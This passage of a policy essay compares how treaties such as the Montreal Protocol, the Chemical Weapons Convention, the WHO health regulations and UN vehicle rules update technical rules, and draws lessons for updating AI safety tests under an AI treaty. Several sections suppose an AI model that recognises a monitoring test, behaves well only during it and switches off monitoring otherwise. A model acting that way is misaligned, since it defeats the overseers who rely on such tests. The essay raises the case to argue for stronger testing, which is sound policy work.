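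Independent measurement makes the scientists' advice harder to ignore. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, the panels reported a continuing gap between countries' declared emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, and the amount that instruments detect in the atmosphere. The parties asked for further analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements. Even if a government leaves a factory out of its report, the factory's emissions still enter the atmosphere, where scientists can measure the total. AI has no equivalent place where every country's hidden violations accumulate and can be measured.

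### Exemptions for essential and critical uses

Parties would have found it hard to accept a limit of zero on every use at once. For CFCs and several other chemicals, the zero limit applies except where the parties agree to permit an amount for essential uses. The 1990 text on halons, which are used to fight fires, described essential uses as those "for which no adequate alternatives are available". The best-known essential use of CFCs was in asthma inhalers, which patients needed while manufacturers developed and tested replacements.

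Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used against soil pests, has a similar exemption for critical uses. A US environmental group later sued over how far the parties' decisions on this exemption bound the US government. The protocol's controls also exclude methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, so countries need no permission for those uses.

Some uses of a chemical can continue long after its phase-out date. Developed countries had to stop producing halons for ordinary uses in 1994, but a working group of the parties was still discussing halon 1301 in civil aircraft in July 2026, according to IISD (2026). Owners can keep using old stocks because the protocol does not count recycled chemicals as production.

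A state that wants an exemption for an essential or critical use has to persuade the other parties, whereas an ICAO member can declare a difference on its own. Such exemptions let the parties set a strict general rule without waiting for the hardest case. For AI, the parties could allow a developer to run a model that had failed a test, but only in an isolated laboratory to find out why it failed. They should give any such exemption an end date, because a developer will rarely volunteer that it no longer needs one.

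### The fund and the limits on trade

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first controlled chemicals received ten extra years to meet the early limits. Since 1990 they have also had a right to financial help. The Multilateral Fund pays their "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. Richer parties pay into the fund, and both groups have balanced representation on the committee that runs it.

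In Article 5 of the protocol, the parties acknowledge that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this funding. If a country says that inadequate help has left it unable to meet a limit, the other parties cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it until their next meeting has considered the matter. These terms make an adjustment without an opt-out easier to accept.

The amount is always in dispute. Before the November 2026 meeting, TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That is 41% to 57% of the estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat called it adequate. If the shortfall slows projects, developing countries will have good reason to resist the next adjustment.

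Trade restrictions discourage states from staying outside the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A non-party could trade only if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the protocol's limits. For a chemical added by an amendment, "non-party" includes any state that has not accepted the limits on that chemical, so a party that ignores the amendment can lose its suppliers and customers for it. Governments delayed the trade restrictions on HFCs until 2033.

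The International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* (2022) credits the trade limits with drawing in more countries and preventing free riding, in which a state benefits from a treaty without sharing its costs. The limits also strengthen the rule that a dissatisfied party can only leave, because a state that left would lose much of its market.

An AI treaty could restrict exports of advanced chips to non-parties, or stop developers in those countries from renting data centres in party states. This would put pressure on countries that import computing power. The pressure would be much weaker if the United States stayed out, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and the parties would be cutting themselves off from their main supplier.

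### Which AI rules could change by adjustment

An adjustment changes a number or a date for something already on an agreed list. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would suit this procedure well. Suppose a treaty requires special approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the original limit, would produce an equally capable model. The parties could lower the limit as they did for CFCs, and everyone would understand the new figure.

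"Adequate alignment" has no such unit. Governments that disagreed about how quickly to give up CFCs could still agree on how many tonnes a factory had made. They have no comparable way to add up the misbehaviour of every model in a country, and researchers still dispute what to measure. If a meeting could redefine "adequate" by adjustment, a state that joined would be accepting duties that nobody could yet describe. Few parliaments would approve that without a right to opt out.

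The analogy is stronger for the parts of an alignment standard that are thresholds or dates, such as the pass mark for a test, the number of runs, how often a developer must repeat the test, and the date a new version becomes compulsory. In the monitoring test described earlier, the parties could lower the permitted rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without changing the main text.

A stricter limit would not fix a bad test, however, and the parties would need to replace the test itself. The model in that example, with a real rate of 1 in 100 and a measured rate of 1 in 1,000, would fail under the new limit. But if its successor had the same real rate and recognised 99 in 100 test runs as tests, its measured rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, and it would pass.

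The ozone treaty offers a partial precedent for that too. In 1995 the parties used an adjustment to cut methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, so that each tonne counted for a seventh less. This corrected the measurement of a harm the treaty already covered. Version 2 of the monitoring test would do much the same by measuring the same dangerous behaviour more accurately. A test for a different danger, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, would be more like adding a new chemical and should need an amendment. Disputes over whether a danger is new would be more common than with chemicals, which can be identified by their formulas.

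Suppose the treaty lets the parties replace a test by adjustment, and they propose version 2 when it appears in January 2030. With six months' notice and about eight months from adoption to legal effect, version 2 would bind State C in roughly March 2031, and C could not exempt itself. That is about 14 months, compared with at least 24 under the SOLAS procedure with the same notice. Negotiators of an AI treaty could shorten both the notice period and the delay after adoption, because a test needs less preparation than a new refrigerant.

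Companies may still be unable to comply. Chemical makers that lost the market for CFCs could sell substitutes, but a developer whose model fails an alignment test may have no known way to fix the model. A deadline would then amount to a ban on release until somebody found a fix. That may be the right outcome for a dangerous model, but governments should recognise this effect when they vote on the deadline.

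Some scholars also doubt that the legal procedure explains the treaty's success. According to the International Science Council, Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that the protocol succeeded because it began with a thin consensus and then helped companies and regulators learn from experiments which solutions worked. On this view, an AI treaty that copied Article 2(9) without the panels and exemptions would leave out the most useful part. The CFC record fits their argument, since the parties tightened the limits as substitutes improved. But the parties could quickly turn what they learned into law that bound everyone because the treaty already contained a clause for doing so.

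Governments would be more willing to give up the opt-out in an AI treaty if they knew which numbers others could change. The treaty could list those numbers and limit how much one adjustment could change each of them, for example to a factor of ten for a pass mark. A larger change would need several adjustments or an amendment, giving a worried government time to object without letting it exempt its own developers.

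## Other procedures: chemical weapons, health and vehicle rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can outvote a government that opposes an adjustment, but other treaties handle opposition differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection moves a technical change from the quick procedure to a meeting of all the parties. Each member of the World Health Organization (WHO) can reject, for itself, a change to the organization's health regulations. A 1958 agreement on vehicles lets states choose which regulations to apply.

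### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats amendments and technical changes separately. A majority of all parties must vote for an amendment, with none voting against, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. The amendment then binds all parties, including those that abstained.

A quicker procedure covers purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes. The drafters settled some borderline cases in advance by requiring this procedure for every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which lists the substances that parties must declare and open to inspection. They required an amendment for any change to the detailed rules on challenge inspections, which a party can request when it suspects another of cheating.

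The quick procedure has six steps:

1. A party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. The Director-General circulates it to all parties.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the OPCW's Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
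4. The parties have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote, decides at its next session.
6. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

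A proposal that nobody opposes therefore takes about a year to become binding.

A change to the list of chemical weapons binds every party, with no opt-out, so silence counts as consent only if no party objects. At ICAO or the IMO, a government that dislikes a rule can exempt itself, and the others can go ahead without it.

An objecting state gains time and a debate, but it can still be outvoted. Under Article VIII of the convention, the Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

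### How Novichok agents joined the list

The convention entered into force in April 1997, and its lists of chemicals did not change for more than 20 years. In 2011, the OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, but they had no information that could confirm what the chemicals were.

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning nearby in June, with the same chemical, killed one person. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces what followed at the OPCW.

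Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the list in April 2018. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change, but only a party can start the procedure. No party did so until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal. Russia followed with its own.

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
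| Council's recommendation | Adopt (by consensus, 14 January 2019) | Reject (by vote, 25 February 2019) |
| Objection to the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference's decision | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted in modified form, 27 November 2019 |

Russia had dissociated itself from the Council's consensus in January without opposing it, then objected 85 days into the 90-day period. The Council had recommended rejecting Russia's own proposal, largely because Russia offered its five elements as a package and the OPCW's staff found that one did not meet the criteria for the list. Burundi's objection kept that proposal under consideration, since a party can challenge a recommendation to reject as well as one to adopt.

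Both proposals therefore went to the Conference. Russia modified its text in the meantime. The two sides could not agree on a merged version, so the Conference adopted both proposals together, by consensus and with a single stroke of the gavel. The changes added Novichoks and another family of nerve agents, the carbamates. They were due to take effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General's notification, according to Costanzi Research. (Kelle gives 20 June, which is 180 days after the date of OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).)

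Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have become binding in about October 2019, so the objection delayed the change by roughly eight months. It also led to a wider list that Russia accepted, at a time when Britain was accusing Russia of using one of the chemicals. A forced vote in the spring might have been quicker, but it would have given Russia more reason to dispute the result.

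A gap in the new list appeared almost immediately. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In tests requested by Germany, the OPCW found a nerve agent that was on none of the lists, although its structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. The lists only set out which chemicals parties must declare and inspectors must monitor. Kelle recommends that the parties reaffirm the criterion, since a list cannot cover everything a general ban covers.

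An AI treaty could combine a general duty with a list in the same way. Like the unlisted nerve agent, a model that recognises the monitoring test and behaves well only during it satisfies the list without being safe. If the treaty also banned releasing any model that its developer knew, or should have known, would switch off its monitoring, passing version 1 would not be a complete defence.

At least one draft AI agreement borrows from Article XV, and the main risk of this is delay. Suppose a party proposes version 2 of the monitoring test in January 2030. If nobody objects, it becomes binding around the end of the year. If State C objects and the parties' conference meets every November, it becomes binding in about May 2031, even if every other state votes for it. C has then gained five months for its developers without giving anything up. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a special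 meeting within a few weeks of any objection.

### Opting out of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the WHO's binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to diseases that may spread between countries. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopts changes to them. The WHO's Director-General then notifies states of each change, and they have ten months to reject it. The change enters into force twelve months after the notification for every state that has not rejected it.

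States that reject the change can stay on the old rules, but they cannot block it for the others, no matter how many states reject it. Under tacit acceptance in shipping, by contrast, enough objections stop an amendment for everyone.

The periods used to be 18 months for rejection and 24 months for entry into force. The Assembly shortened them in 2022 by amending the regulations, and the amendment took the full 24 months to enter into force. A few states rejected the shorter periods and kept the old ones. States that join an AI treaty with a slow update procedure could also shorten it later by amendment, but that amendment would have to go through the slow procedure.

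The Assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Governments had argued over access to medicines, technology transfer, finance and a compliance mechanism, and agreed on much less than the original proposals contained. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". They entered into force in most WHO member states on 19 September 2025, according to South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries.

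The amendments took effect 12 months after notification but more than 15 months after adoption. The WHO took over three months to make the texts in its six official languages match, and the period for rejection could not start until it finished. For an AI test that might become obsolete within a year, a treaty body would do better to prepare the translations before the vote.

The amendments still moved much faster than an ordinary treaty is likely to. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, covers some of the same subjects but needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

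### The US rejection of the 2024 amendments

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement that day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority and had gone through without enough public input. They also objected to "vague and broad" terms and to digital health documents. They noted that, without a rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO.

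South Centre argues that the amendments give the WHO no new powers. It has the stronger case on emergency recommendations, because the regulations define these as non-binding advice. But the amendments did add duties for governments, and a state that said nothing would have accepted them. The American complaint about vague terms also has some merit, since a state bound by its silence has less reason to study what those terms might mean.

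The timing also mattered, because the United States had joined the consensus in June 2024 under President Joe Biden, and Donald Trump took office in January 2025, four months into the period for rejection. A long rejection period gives parliaments time to read a change, but also lets a new government undo its predecessor's decision. A period of two or three months in an AI treaty would overlap with fewer elections, though the parties would need enough technical staff to assess each new test in that time.

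States can also accept an amendment with a reservation to part of it. If at least a third of the other states object, the Health Assembly can refuse the reservation by majority vote on the ground that it defeats the purpose of the regulations. States can reject a whole amendment without any such review, so a government that dislikes one clause may find that easier. An AI treaty that restricted partial opt-outs would therefore need to restrict complete ones too.

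The United States remains bound by the earlier version of the regulations, so it still has to report dangerous outbreaks, and other countries keep most of the benefit of its participation. They would keep much less if the United States rejected an updated AI test, because US developers build many of the models it covers, and the earlier version might no longer detect anything.

### Vehicle regulations that states choose to apply

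The 1958 UN agreement on vehicle regulations has 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. It works through type approval, in which a national authority assesses a design once and the manufacturer can then sell every vehicle built to it. The parties negotiate in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A new regulation goes through four stages:

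1. Experts from governments and industry draft the regulation in a working party.
2. The parties vote. At least half of them must take part, and four fifths of those voting must be in favour.
3. The UN notifies all parties, which have six months to state their disagreement. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.
4. It enters into force for the parties that choose to apply it. Each of them must recognise approvals that the others grant under it.

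Changes to an existing regulation go through a similar vote and six-month period, but only the parties that apply the regulation take part. A party can stop applying a regulation by giving a year's notice.

The procedure does not need universal agreement because a government that dislikes a regulation can keep its own rules instead of applying it, and so has little reason to block it. A government that does apply the regulation benefits because its manufacturers can sell in all the other participating markets without a new approval in each. The EU has gone further and replaced more than 50 of its own directives with UN regulations (European Commission, 2025).

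The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement but belong to a parallel one from 1998, whose parties adopt global technical regulations by consensus. A party that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but can still decide not to adopt it. No party has to recognise foreign approvals.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. It put the same technical requirements into both agreements.

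| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | UN Regulation 185 | Global technical regulation |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | Consensus of 12 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, with three abstentions |
| Legal effect | Binds the parties that apply it | Each party decides whether to adopt it at home |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | Required | Not required |

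Both sets of rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for its stated use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which the law firm Covington published seven weeks before the vote, the manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer sets out its claims, arguments and evidence, and a public authority or a designated assessor reviews them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) confirms that the adopted regulation kept this approach.

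Manufacturers must also have an auditor examine how they manage safety and prove that their simulations and other test environments are credible. After sale, they must monitor and report on how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must record safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This reduces the need for updates. When researchers find a better way to test a driving system, a reviewer can ask why the safety case does not use it, and the parties do not have to vote on a new test. The forum is also preparing a guidance document that explains the requirements without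 adding obligations, and it can revise this document more easily than the regulation.

The legal steps are fairly quick. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an official who told AFP that the regulation under the 1958 agreement should enter into force in January 2027, about seven months after the vote. UN News reported that it would take only about a month, but January fits the six months that the agreement gives parties to disagree.

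The drafting was much slower. Canada's representative traced the work back a decade, and the group that wrote the rules began in 2019. It held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in its last two years (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Other experts had to revise existing regulations that assumed a human driver. By June they had submitted 92 proposals affecting 88 regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies in China and the United States had put about 8,000 robotaxis on the road by the end of 2025.

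The group saved some time by leaving questions open. In May, for example, the advocacy organization Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" include animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to react to insects. The group moved the discussion to a meeting in July, after the vote. Drafters of an AI standard could also adopt a first version with known gaps, as long as a later meeting had a date and a mandate to fill them.

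### Recognising another country's safety case

Mutual recognition is harder to justify for a safety case than for a simple test. Competent laboratories that measure the same brakes should get nearly the same result, but authorities that read the same safety case may disagree about whether its argument is convincing, and the importing country must accept the approving country's decision. In January, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to those receiving an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to those granting one.

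To see why this would matter for AI, suppose ten national authorities each have a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the safety case for an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that applied to all ten would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one that accepted it, and the other countries would then have to recognise the approval. In practice the figure would be lower, because authorities that see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. But a developer could also choose an authority it knew to be lenient. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by making developers disclose earlier refusals and by letting any party demand a joint review before it recognises an approval.

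An AI agreement based on the 1958 one would let willing states begin without waiting for the United States or China, and access to their combined market would give foreign developers a reason to meet the standard. It would do little about AI models that developers never try to sell there. The United States and China, which have the largest robotaxi fleets, have accepted the new driving rules only as a template for their own law, and they might well treat an AI standard the same way.

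## When an update binds a state that did not agree to it

Suppose the parliament of State C ratifies an AI treaty in 2028, after studying version 1 of the monitoring test. In 2030 the other parties replace that test with version 2 by a two-thirds vote, under a clause that allows no opt-out, and C's delegate votes against the change. A year later, C's government has to apply version 2 and stop one of the country's companies from releasing a model that meets every requirement C's parliament approved.

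### The objection and the reply

C's legislators have a serious complaint. Foreign governments made this law, and C's voters cannot remove them the way they can remove their own legislators for passing a bad one. C's parliament never debated what version 2 would cost and had no chance to change it. A parliament elected in 2035 would have even less say, because it would inherit both the rule and the procedure.

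The complaint can also arise when a government votes yes. A minister who cannot get a rule through parliament could support it at an international meeting, then tell parliament that the country has no choice.

Consent also has practical value. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues that review by national institutions gives treaties a legitimacy that encourages states to obey them. This matters because international law has few ways to punish a state that disobeys. Governments have also defended consent. Helfer cites a 1985 UN review that records strong objections to a UN Secretariat suggestion that some treaties should bind every state that had neither voted against them nor opted out.

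The usual reply is that C did consent, because its parliament ratified a text containing the update clause and so accepted later tests made under it. Legislatures do something similar at home when they pass a law and let a ministry set the details. Oona Hathaway, whom Helfer quotes, sets out the argument, without necessarily endorsing it, that a state may not foresee every decision but knowingly joins a process that will change its obligations.

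Christian Tomuschat rejected this reasoning in 1993. He called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction", because a state that accepts a voting procedure has not accepted the substance of every amendment that may be adopted under it. Helfer adds that the comparison with national law is weak. A national government can enforce a ministry's rule against people who dislike it, but states can often ignore international rules they dislike.

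### Small updates and large ones

The argument that a state accepted an update by accepting the update procedure is convincing when a careful legislator could have foreseen the change, such as a slightly stricter pass mark or a better test for the same behaviour. It is much weaker if the parties use a treaty about testing to limit computing power or charge a fee on every model. Consent to the procedure is then a poor substitute for consent to the rule, as opponents of shipping's Net-Zero Framework argued.

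An update can have large effects and still be foreseeable. The adjustments that turned the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out were a huge change for the chemical industry. But they concerned the same chemicals, and the protocol's preamble already named their elimination as the ultimate objective, so a parliament could have foreseen the phase-out from the treaty's text.

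Small updates can also add up to a large one. Suppose each update may tighten the limit on a model's failure rate by at most a factor of ten. After four updates, a limit of 1 in 1,000 could become 1 in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit, a developer would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure before the updates and about 30 million after them. A treaty could prevent this by also capping the total change, perhaps at a factor of 100, and requiring fresh ratification beyond that.

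### Whether these procedures still rest on consent

Many environmental treaties give decisions of this kind to a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the states that have joined. According to Fitzmaurice (2023), states created these conferences after 1972 to manage the treaties more efficiently and flexibly. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, call them "autonomous". The conferences have lawmaking powers of their own, which makes them more than diplomatic meetings, though they are not international organisations in the traditional sense.

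Churchill and Ulfstein note that some writers call such a power "legislative" only if the minority cannot opt out, and "quasi-legislative" if it can. In those terms, a Montreal adjustment is legislative, while an ICAO standard is quasi-legislative because a state can notify a difference.

Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that these innovations do not depart significantly from the principle of consent. Helfer, citing Jutta Brunnée, describes the conferences as "issue-specific equivalents of global legislatures". Brunnée sees lawmaking as a continuing interaction among governments, of which formal consent is only one part. On her view, C's complaint would be weaker if its experts had helped to write version 2, and stronger if a few rich states had drafted it in private.

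Helfer calls an obligation nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not ratified or otherwise actively accepted it. His most striking example is from September 2001, when the UN Security Council ordered all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The Council acted less than three weeks after the terrorist attacks on the United States, and it took the core rules from a treaty that only four states had ratified.

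Binding states without their consent addresses what Helfer calls the "participation deficit", in which states that contribute to a problem stay outside the treaty. But it can worsen the "compliance deficit", because states have less reason to obey rules they did not choose. Helfer argues that the outcome depends largely on incentives. Every state may gain from acting against terrorist financing as long as the others act too, whereas each state would rather leave pollution cuts to the others.

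AI safety has elements of both. A government does not want a dangerous model loose in its networks, but it also does not want its companies to fall behind foreign rivals. Suppose version 2 costs C's developers $10 billion, prevents $4 billion of expected harm in C and prevents $30 billion of expected harm elsewhere. The world gains $24 billion, but C loses $6 billion. A vote that binds C does not remove that loss, so C still has a reason to cheat. The other parties could remove that reason by offering benefits worth more than $6 billion to C, such as access to their markets, only if it complies. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and fund work this way.

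Requiring every state to agree to every update would not necessarily leave C free to choose. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) studied antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing, and found that international law had largely kept its consensual character, but that states increasingly bypassed it through informal and unilateral governance, which relied less on consent and was often strongly hierarchical. If C could veto version 2, the United States or the EU might impose a similar test on anyone who wanted to buy its chips or sell to its customers, and C would have no vote on that test.

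Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, doubt that formal consent protects most states from powerful ones. They quote Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to the "consent" people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system. For a small state with no AI developers, a vote in a treaty body could be worth more than a right to refuse that it is rarely in a position to use.

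### What happens at home

An update can bind a state internationally without changing the law its companies must follow. According to an analysis from Columbia Law School, the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion identified two cases in which decisions of treaty parties can bind: when the treaty explicitly authorises such decisions, or when they amount to a later agreement on how to interpret it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

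National constitutions determine how an update takes effect in domestic law. Article 93 of the Dutch constitution gives direct effect to treaty provisions and resolutions of international institutions once they are published, if their content can bind everyone. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes domestic law only through legislation, but Parliament can provide for updates in advance. Since 2015, it has allowed ministers to write shipping regulations that refer to an international document as amended from time to time.

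An AI treaty would probably need national rules in both countries. A clause that begins "Each Party shall ensure" places a duty on governments, so a regulator would still have to turn version 2 into an order that developers must obey.

### NRDC v. EPA

The D.C. Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court, ruled on this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about the soil pesticide methyl bromide. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had used an adjustment to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

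The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and held an extraordinary meeting the following March, where they approved 8,942 tonnes. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and consumption, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that countries should take available stocks into account and allow new production only after taking every feasible step to reduce use.

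In December 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the whole exemption, but the agency would not disclose their size. It also let farmers without a critical use draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production and consumption would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

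NRDC relied on the Clean Air Act, which lets the agency grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that since the protocol left the exemptions to the parties, the agency had to obey their decisions, including the conditions. The court held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them.

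The court called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree". The protocol contained no conditions for the parties to interpret, so their decisions filled a gap instead of explaining an unclear term. Judge Randolph compared the case to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If delegates later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, he wrote, nobody would say they had changed American law. The court also noted that the other parties had not used the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

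A constitutional concern lay behind this reading. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court interpreted the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether this would be unconstitutional. A case note titled *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* treats the constitutional passage as dicta, meaning remarks the court did not need for its decision. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

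The ruling leaves open what would happen with an adjustment, because both sides accepted that the decisions were not adjustments. The Clean Air Act treats adjustments differently from decisions, since it defines the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". NRDC would therefore have had a much better argument under the statute if the protocol's parties had put the conditions in an adjustment.

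The constitutional worry, however, might apply even more strongly to adjustments, which change the treaty's own limits without a Senate vote. The government could answer that Congress accepted them in advance, for a known list of chemicals and a known purpose. That answer is reasonable, but the D.C. Circuit did not say whether it would be enough.

Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide itself. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the agency to follow the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and to be no stricter. Because this reference was fixed, the agency could not have used that provision to follow the parties if they had later brought the phase-out forward.

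If the United States joined an AI treaty, its implementing law would need to state which updates the regulator must follow. Without that provision, an American court would probably treat a new version of a test as a political commitment. The United States would then be committed to other governments to use the new test, but its developers could lawfully continue with the old one.

### What each safeguard costs in safety

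Parliaments accept delegation more easily when the treaty limits it. Helfer reports that treaties usually combine majority voting with ratification, or acceptance by silence with adoption by consensus. They rarely let a large majority bind every state with neither ratification nor a right to opt out. Each limit also leaves some danger uncontrolled, and with AI the people exposed to it may live in other countries.

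| Safeguard | What an outvoted state gains | Possible cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Defined subject | Other states cannot use the clause to create unrelated duties | A danger that nobody listed has to wait for an amendment |
| Stated purpose | Grounds to challenge an update that serves some other aim | Arguments about purpose can delay an urgent update |
| High voting threshold | It needs fewer allies: of 150 voting states, 51 can block a two-thirds vote, but 31 can block a four-fifths vote | A small group can keep a failed test in force for everyone |
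| Notice | Time to consult parliament and companies | Developers can release models under the old test in the meantime |
| Opt-out | It can refuse the update and remain a party | Other countries stay exposed to models that met only the old test |
| Expiry date | Its parliament can reconsider the rule | Protection can lapse because nobody renewed it |
| Withdrawal | It can end all its duties under the treaty | Other states lose everything it had promised, including reports and inspections |

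Limiting updates to a defined subject and a stated purpose usually weakens safety the least, because every developer still has to follow updates within those limits. An opt-out can weaken it much more. Suppose ten states host frontier developers. Each state has a 10% chance a year of letting an unsafe model through under version 1 of the standard, and a 1% chance under version 2. If the chances are independent and all ten states adopt version 2, the chance of at least one unsafe release in a year is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If one state opts out and stays on version 1, the chance rises to about 18%, and if three do, to about 32%.

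States do use opt-outs on this scale. In one example from *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, Australia had accepted none of 20 newly added substances, India eight and China 11.

An outvoted state may not comply with an update even if the treaty bans opt-outs. Helfer writes that such a state can renegotiate, use an escape clause, leave or disobey. He expects disobedience to be most common, because the alternatives are slow, burdensome or unavailable. In the early 1990s, countries of the former Soviet Union could not meet their Montreal Protocol limits. According to Scott Barrett, whom Helfer quotes, leaving would have made them worse off and the other parties refused to renegotiate, so non-compliance may have seemed attractive.

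Secret disobedience would be more dangerous than an open refusal, as with an undeclared difference at ICAO. A ban on opt-outs is therefore most useful where the parties can check compliance and can withhold something from a state that disobeys. The ozone parties could do both when Mauritania broke the rules, and they removed its status as a developing country, so it lost important benefits.

Withdrawal protects a state only if it can leave soon enough. Churchill and Ulfstein note that a state must have been a party to the Montreal Protocol for four years before it may withdraw. It must also give a year's notice, so a new party could spend five years following adjustments it opposes. A term that long would discourage governments from joining an AI treaty, since nobody can predict what tests will require in five years. But if a state could leave within weeks, it could avoid any update by threatening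 to withdraw.

Putting an expiry date on the power to update the tests would be safer than putting one on the tests themselves. If version 2 expired, developers might return to version 1, which no longer detects anything, or have no test at all. If the power to make new versions expired every six years unless parliaments renewed it, version 2 would stay in force while they decided. C's parliament would regularly get the vote it missed in 2030, but if the power were not renewed, the treaty's tests would slowly go out of date.

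## How long updates take, compared with the pace of AI

Developers keep releasing models while a treaty is being updated, so negotiators need to know how long an update takes and how much AI changes in that time.

### Five parts of the delay

The total delay is the sum of five parts:

1. Noticing: the rule stops working, and some time later somebody asks the treaty body to change it.
2. Drafting: experts write a text that governments can consider.
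3. Adoption: governments receive the proposal, study it and vote.
4. Objection period: states can refuse the change, or wait for it to become binding.
5. National law and practice: regulators put the rule into domestic law and companies start to follow it.

A government can prepare its own regulations during the objection period, so the last part includes only the time left after the rule becomes binding. The table lists the length of each part in months.

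| Procedure | Noticing | Drafting | Adoption | Objection period | National law and practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, typical | 6 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 47 |
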